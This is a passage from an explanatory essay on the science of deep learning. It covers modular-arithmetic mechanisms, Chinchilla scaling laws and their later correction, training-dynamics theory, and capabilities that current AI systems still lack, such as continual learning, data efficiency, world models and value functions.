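The rotation method has helped to explain other networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained to multiply on a clock do so by adding positions in a list, much as a slide rule multiplies by adding lengths. On a clock with seven hours, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 and 6 are second and third in this list, their product is the fifth entry, 5. (The ordinary product is 12, which is 5 more than 7.) The paper also shows that the networks' method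 had seemed different and messier because researchers analysed multiplication with mathematics suited to addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes similar periodic features in a network that does its sums with pictures of numbers.

However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that different training settings can lead a network to add in a different way, so an explanation of one network may not apply to another that does the same task. A better test of understanding is to build something with it. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) does this with networks designed to allow only arrangements suited to rotation. These networks are expected to skip the long period of memorising.

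### The coefficients of scaling

Developers need none of this to choose the size of a language model, since they can use scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, and in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The published constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

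For Chinchilla, their model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

*L* = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

A model with this loss is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and its training took roughly as much computation. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Its extra parameters lowered the loss by less than its shortage of text raised it.

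Gopher's designers followed the advice of the time. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended using most of any extra computation for a larger network. With ten times the computation, a developer would make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the network and the text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their rule of thumb is 20 tokens of text per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on one or two.

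*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes Kaplan's result to measurements taken early in training, which made large networks with little training look better than they were. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song argued in 2024 that much of the difference came from how Kaplan's team counted parameters.

The new formula also needed correcting. Hoffmann's team had estimated the best model size for Gopher's budget in three ways. Two gave somewhat under 70 billion parameters, but the formula gave 40 billion. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from a published graph and found that the formula fitted the data poorly. A member of the original team traced the error to a fitting program that had stopped too soon. With the corrected constants, the best size for Chinchilla's budget is about 73 billion parameters, close to the size DeepMind had built. The correction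 only changes the predicted loss from 1.94 to 1.97, so a developer checking only the loss could easily have missed the mistake.

Much as with the Smeaton coefficient, designers relied on a number measured under other conditions and built large machines that did worse than they should have. But the Wrights could have found a better value in print, whereas nobody seems to have published a better rule for language models before Hoffmann.

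Like the Smeaton coefficient, the constants of a scaling law are right only under certain conditions. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) refits them for models that fill in gaps throughout a text instead of adding one token at a time, and finds that these models need 2.2 to 6.7 times the data given by Hoffmann's rule. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula fits past results well but becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated. The rule also leaves out the compute needed to run a finished model, so developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

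### What theorists can now predict

Nobody can yet explain why α and β have the values they do. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes many proposed explanations, most of which attribute the values to patterns in the data. No theory reliably predicts the values in realistic cases, though the review mentions recent progress by Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues.

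Theorists have done better with *η*, the step size used in training. In ordinary networks the best step size shrinks as the network gets wider, so a value that works in a small trial may ruin a large training run. Greg Yang and colleagues studied networks in the limit of infinite width and worked out how to rescale a network so that the best step size stays nearly the same as width increases. Developers can then find the step size on a small model and use it on a large one. This is deep learning's closest parallel to the Wrights' propeller, which they designed by calculation because trials were too expensive. Later work partly explains why the method succeeds at practical widths, which the original theory did not cover.

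Recent theory also explains something strange about how training proceeds. Suppose the error near its lowest point is ½*sw*², where *w* is the distance from that point and *s* measures how sharply the error curves. Each training step then changes the distance to

new *w* = (1 − *ηs*) × old *w*

With a step size *η* of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, each step multiplies *w* by −0.5, so training overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. With a curvature of 25, each step multiplies *w* by −1.5, so training moves farther away. The limit is a curvature of 2/*η*, here 20. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature usually climbs to this limit and then hovers there while the network keeps learning, although one would expect training either to stay well below the limit or to fail on reaching it.

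Other theorists worked out that the overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues published equations for the average path that training takes, and according to Simon and colleagues these match experiments closely. The equations apply to training that uses all the data at every step. Language models train on a small part of the data at a time, and nobody has fully extended the theory to that case.

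Theorists have also made accurate predictions about some image generators by assuming that the network relies mainly on nearby parts of the picture. These are real advances, but the researchers who wrote the review work on such theories and have an interest in presenting them favourably. Even so, they concede that training and using large models is still "more alchemy than science".

### Is this a theory of intelligence?

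Much of this theory concerns training in general. An equation for the step size should apply both to a network memorising random labels and to one learning to recognise frogs. Only the second learns anything useful about the world, so the equation cannot by itself explain what makes a network intelligent. Simon and colleagues compare the theory of training to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its abilities and goals to psychology. They accept that the theory of training is the furthest of the three from a model's behaviour, and argue that each level needs the others.

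Some researchers are more hopeful about explaining what networks have in common. Networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations, and as language models improve, their representations become more like those of vision models. If this happens because the networks reflect the same structure in the world, a theory of that structure might apply to brains as well. But how similar the representations seem depends heavily on how researchers compare them, and the resemblance to brains is disputed.

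Explaining networks has revealed mechanisms, but no clear example of a function that nobody had named. Rotation is an unexpected way to add, but addition is an old function, and induction heads also do something people already knew how to do. The best candidate for a new function is perhaps the last stage of grokking, when the network discards memorised answers because it now has a general method. Discarding them contributes to performance, since the network's results on new sums improved only at that stage. But engineers had already included weight decay to discourage memorising, and psychologists have long known that people forget details while remembering the gist.

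The way researchers study networks makes them unlikely to discover a function that has not already been named. Nanda and colleagues could confirm that their network was adding because they had trained it to add. When researchers do not know what a part of a network is for, they have no right answer to check their explanation against, so they mostly explain functions they already recognise. The fact that they have found no unnamed functions this way is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

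## Which abilities do today's systems still lack, and does the gap point to something unknown?

Researchers who look inside networks mostly find functions they can already name, so a machine's failures may be a better guide to unknown functions. Four gaps come up often in current arguments: learning from experience after training, learning from as little data as a child, understanding the physical world, and judging what is worth doing. By Kokotajlo's two conditions, each gap is a serious obstacle only if AI needs the missing property and researchers are unlikely to find it soon.

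### Learning on the job

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models that do single tasks well still make frustrating employees because they don't improve with practice as people do. A model starts every job with the same parameters and whatever notes someone gives it. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, writing down what went wrong, and handing the notes to the next student, who has never touched the instrument.

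Developers normally keep a deployed model's parameters fixed, partly because new training can damage old knowledge, as it did in the 1989 addition experiment. Another reason is that millions of people use the same parameters, so something the model learned from one customer could appear in another's conversation. Users could also teach it bad habits. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users, within a day because people had got it to write abuse. And a model that keeps changing is no longer the one its developer tested. Keeping parameters fixed is therefore partly a choice, and does not by itself show that nobody knows how to make a model keep learning.

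Developers do update their models, but in large batches. *TFGN* (2026) puts these at around a trillion tokens each. It also describes a smaller round of training, on Chinese text, after which a model began to put Chinese characters into English prose. Mixing old examples into the new data helps, much as replay is thought to help the brain. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes models with up to 10 billion parameters that learned new collections of text this way and forgot almost nothing. When researchers trained models on a series of new instructions instead, the models forgot more as their size rose from 1 to 7 billion parameters, so making models larger does not obviously solve the problem. Some of that loss was superficial, because the models still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it to the old tasks.

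Notes, long prompts and *retrieval*, in which software searches a store of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, can replace much learning. They work well for facts, such as a customer's address, but less well for skills that are hard to write down. Prompts also fill up. At 20,000 words a day, what an employee reads and hears would fill a million-token prompt in less than forty days. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* lists what a system should be able to do with a new fact besides repeat it, such as dropping beliefs that the fact contradicts and recalling the fact when a question only hints at it.

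*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models improve over a series of related tasks. The tasks in each series share something the model can discover only by doing them, such as an opponent's strategy or the layout of a large program. The models often read too much into the latest result or failed to reuse what they had found. Leaving earlier work in the prompt worked better than systems built specially to manage memory. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with an average reward of 0.196, while the company's more capable Opus 4.7 scored 0.183 and gained less from experience. The scores are too close to rank the two models, but they are no evidence that a more capable model learns more on the job. Newer models may do better, though *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tested eleven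 versions of leading models that October, still calls this kind of learning a key challenge.

Other researchers have tried changing the model's parameters. In SEAL, a 2025 method by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, a model reads a passage, writes its own training examples about it and trains on them. Its accuracy on questions about passages it could no longer see rose from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent, but it tended to forget earlier passages as it learned later ones. A team at Georgia Tech tested a similar idea on invented news from the 2030s, which no model could have seen before. Inc. Russia reports that the team's method raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma 3, to 79 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for a rival method, but that looking things up still worked better for exact figures such as a hurricane's wind speed. DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme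 yöntemi* describes a "sleep" phase proposed by Google researchers, in which the model stops taking in new material, moves the contents of its short-term memory into newly added parameters, and practises on text it has written itself. This resembles the 1995 theory of complementary learning systems.

A preprint of November 2026 describes a model with 27 billion parameters that edited some of them directly, without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised the model's score on mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Each session started from the original model, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

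Experts disagree about whether AI needs any of this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in February 2026 that broad training and long prompts might be enough. Richard Sutton thinks language models are the wrong place to start, because they do not learn from the consequences of what they do. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks, one after another. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Besides forgetting old tasks, the networks were losing the ability to learn new ones, which is a less familiar problem. Resetting a few little-used units from time to time preserved that ability.

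If animals keep their ability to learn through some comparable renewal, which nobody has shown, that is a small late discovery of the same type as adverse yaw. For jobs that take months to learn, the larger gap meets Kokotajlo's first condition, but for other jobs it may not. It is harder to say whether the gap meets the second. Researchers have worked on forgetting since 1989 without finding a general solution, but they have put serious effort into continual learning in large language models for only a few years.

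### A child's share of words

Children hear between about two and seven million words a year. BabyLM, a yearly contest in training language models on realistic amounts of text, therefore allows at most 100 million words, which is more than even a child at the top of that range hears by age twelve. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. A child hearing seven million words a year would need 1.6 million years to hear that many.

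*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on language models trained on no more than 100 million words of text. In one test, a model passes if it gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". Some entries did about as well on this as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But they did worse than people on tests of understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and they could not reliably learn from examples in a prompt. The organisers note that induction heads, which are thought to help models learn from such examples, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while the contest lets a model process at most a billion words, counting repeats.

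The most successful entries changed the network's design or its training goal. Among models trained only on text, those that used more computation did not do clearly better. This fits the idea that something other than computing power is missing. But in the 100-million-word track, no entry had a better overall average than the previous year's winning model.

In 2026 the BabyLM contest added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Edman and Fraser (2026) report in *Qwenfant* that their entry scored 11 points above their baseline and was in first place when they submitted it. Part of the improvement came from having a large language model summarise and translate the training text. This is useful engineering, but the large model had read far more than any child hears, so the entry is poor evidence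 about children.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) raises a similar objection to the contest as a whole. Speech to children made up only about a tenth of the words that one earlier winner trained on. Models also go through their text up to ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Even with these advantages, models generally do worse than people on grammar, and training on speech to children does not consistently help them. Wilcox et al. (2025), who include organisers of the contest, concluded from its first year that models can learn robust grammar from a human amount of text, but not yet in a way that a child plausibly could.

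Comparing the number of words that children and machines learn from may also exaggerate how inefficiently machines learn, because children start with a brain that evolution has shaped, and they see, hear and touch the things people talk about. Evolution could have supplied good learning rules and a helpful starting arrangement of connections, which might be what the machines lack. It cannot have supplied the equivalent of a trained model, because the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, which a computer could store in 750 megabytes. That is far too little to specify the strengths of the brain's some 100 trillion connections.

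LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, roughly fifty times as much as the text used to train a large language model. Much of that is repetition, since what a child sees usually changes little from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk well, with far less visual information. Pictures do help with learning the meanings of words. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, together with what people said to the child. The network picked the right picture out of four for 62 per cent of the words tested. In the BabyLM contest, however, models that also learn from pictures have not done better than those that learn only from text, perhaps because of how the contest supplies the pictures.

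We can partly check one claim in the argument that Kokotajlo sketched about data efficiency. According to that argument, larger networks do learn more from each example, but if the trend continues, networks a few hundred or a few thousand times larger will still learn less efficiently than people. Learning from little data should also not require a network as big as a brain, on the same argument, so if decades of work on small networks have failed, large ones will not solve the problem quickly. Konwoo Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that known methods, including much stronger weight decay and averaging the predictions of several networks, let a model do as well with about a fifth of the text. That saving is small compared with a gap of 100,000 times. But because of in-context learning, a model needs the trillions of words only once. How serious the gap is depends on whether AI must learn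 quickly from the start or only after training that developers can copy.

### Predicting the world without predicting every pixel

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says the physical world is the most important thing today's systems fail to grasp. He had worked for years on getting networks to predict what happens next in a video, hoping they would learn that space has three dimensions and that objects move separately. He was surprised that prediction worked so well for text and so much less well for video.

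He attributes this to the number of possibilities. A language model can give a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. A black-and-white picture of only ten by ten dots has 2<sup>100</sup> versions, about a million trillion trillion, which is too many to list a probability for each. Most of the detail is also unpredictable. Someone who pushes a glass off a table can predict that it will fall and probably break, but not where each splinter will land. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas by ignoring the positions of its molecules, and LeCun thinks intelligence depends on ignoring details in this way.

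His alternative, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* or JEPA, makes its predictions about summaries of the world. One network, *E*, turns what a camera sees into a short list of numbers. Another, *P*, takes the present summary *E*(*x*) and an action *a*, and predicts the summary of what comes next, *E*(*y*). Training reduces

error = (*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*))²

*E* can learn to turn every picture into zero. *P* then predicts zero every time and the error vanishes, although the system has learned nothing. Much of the work on JEPA has gone into preventing this. A system that avoids it can plan by predicting the results of possible actions and choosing those that should lead to a desired summary. LeCun points out that a plain language model does no such search, and that those that do search mostly write many answers and pick the best.

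There is some evidence for his view. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, showed networks pairs of short films, one of which contained an impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. A network that predicted summaries made larger errors on the impossible film 98 per cent of the time on one set of tests. A network that predicted pixels, and language models that could process video, did little better than chance at telling the films apart. The same year Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then only 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it picked up unfamiliar objects in new laboratories and placed them correctly in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts.

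Systems that do predict pixels have improved too. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates a scene that a user can walk around in and that stays consistent for several minutes. The company's video generator Veo 3, apparently without special training on mazes, could draw a path through small mazes 78 per cent of the time when given ten attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2. Ordinary development seems to be closing this gap, but a convincing film can still get the physics wrong. In 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues had video generators continue films of real experiments, and the most realistic-looking results were not the most accurate.

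LeCun also told Manyika that developers must train language models for every situation they may encounter. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 count against that, though a game with a grid and a few buttons is much simpler than a kitchen. A robot may need a good model of objects while an AI mathematician does not, in which case this gap would meet Kokotajlo's condition of necessity only for some kinds of AI. LeCun expects that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" will be necessary, but if he is right about JEPA, he has already described a good part of the missing idea. Psychologists have written about mental models of the world since the 1940s, so the function itself is not new.

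### Could emotion be the missing part?

Ilya Sutskever, another of AlexNet's makers, now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he described a man whose brain damage had left him without emotions. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions may act as a *value function*, which lets people judge how well things are going long before they know the outcome.

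A value function, written *V*(*s*) in temporal-difference learning, estimates the future reward from a given state. Suppose a model takes 1,000 steps to attempt a problem and gets its only reward at the end. If its approach was hopeless by step 50, a value function could detect that immediately, but without one the model must finish the attempt to learn anything. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a value function.

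Sutskever's evidence was this one man, whom he described from memory. The story closely resembles that of Elliot, a patient in a 1994 book by the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Elliot had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the surgery for it. He did well on intelligence tests but could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some papers, and he lost his job and his savings. Damasio's group found that patients with similar damage kept choosing cards from packs that paid well at first and lost money later. But in 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad packs looked bad from the start, and such patients then chose as well as healthy people. The patients may have done badly in the original game because they had trouble changing their minds, and damage of this kind could affect several functions besides emotion.

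Engineers have long used value functions, so even if Sutskever is right, the function is already familiar. The unknown part would be how people acquire a value function that works for choices about socks, money and friendship. He also said that a system without a value function can do anything a system with one can, only more slowly. By that account, emotion fails Kokotajlo's condition of necessity, unless "more slowly" means too slowly to be useful.

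Sutskever thought a deeper problem was that models generalise far worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain this, since our ancestors had to see and move, but it can hardly have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming, which people also learn from little practice. He took this as a sign that people have some better way of learning. He said he had ideas about what it was but declined to discuss them, so nobody outside his company can judge whether they amount to a new principle.

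### Can a list of known abilities reveal an unknown one?

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to identify the missing abilities more systematically. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide this into ten equally weighted abilities using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of intelligence testing. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that long prompts and retrieval from external sources can hide this weakness.

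Such a list is good at exposing a neglected gap, but the method psychologists used to make it can only detect abilities in which people differ. They gave people many tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. If people who are good at remembering word lists are also good at remembering stories, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. But nearly everyone can see where a grey cup stops and a grey table begins, so a test of that would give nearly everyone the same score and reveal no such pattern. Most of the requirements that building machines has exposed, such as finding outlines or ignoring the colour of the walls when moving a bomb, are also abilities that nearly everyone has.

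Elliot's case suggests the same problem, because he passed tests that did not measure whatever he had lost. If a machine matched people on all ten components but still failed at ordinary jobs, its failures would be evidence of an eleventh component, provided that researchers had first ruled out more ordinary explanations, such as a bad harness or too little time. No system has yet scored close enough to full marks for anyone to try this.

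### How to tell a missing principle from a small machine

A missing principle and insufficient scale should leave different traces. Here are invented error rates for two systems as their developers increase the computation used to train them:

| Training computation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 20% | 30% |
| 100 | 10% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 22.5% |

System A's error rate halves with every step. For System B, only the part of the error rate above 20 per cent halves, so the rate approaches 20 per cent but never falls below it. If people make errors 5 per cent of the time, B will never match them by taking more steps, although A already has. If one design change then cut B's error rate to 5 per cent with no extra computation, that would be good evidence that B had lacked something specific.

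In 2020 Kaplan's team at OpenAI found that recurrent language models predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did, but stopped benefiting from additional context after fewer than 100 tokens. Transformers kept improving, and larger recurrent networks did not catch up. Transformers overcame this limit with attention, an idea researchers had already had for several years.

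A persistently low score can be misleading, however. Scores for some abilities stay near zero and then rise suddenly as networks grow, so a flat curve may only mean that the network is still too small. The test's answer key may also contain errors, which a system can match only by luck. ARC-AGI-3 scores tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, so researchers should vary the harness before they conclude anything about the model.

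If a design change closes a gap, researchers should remove the change and see whether the failure returns. They should also try it in systems with different designs, in case it only fixes a quirk of one design. These tests would not show that the principle behind the change was new, which would require a search of the older literature.
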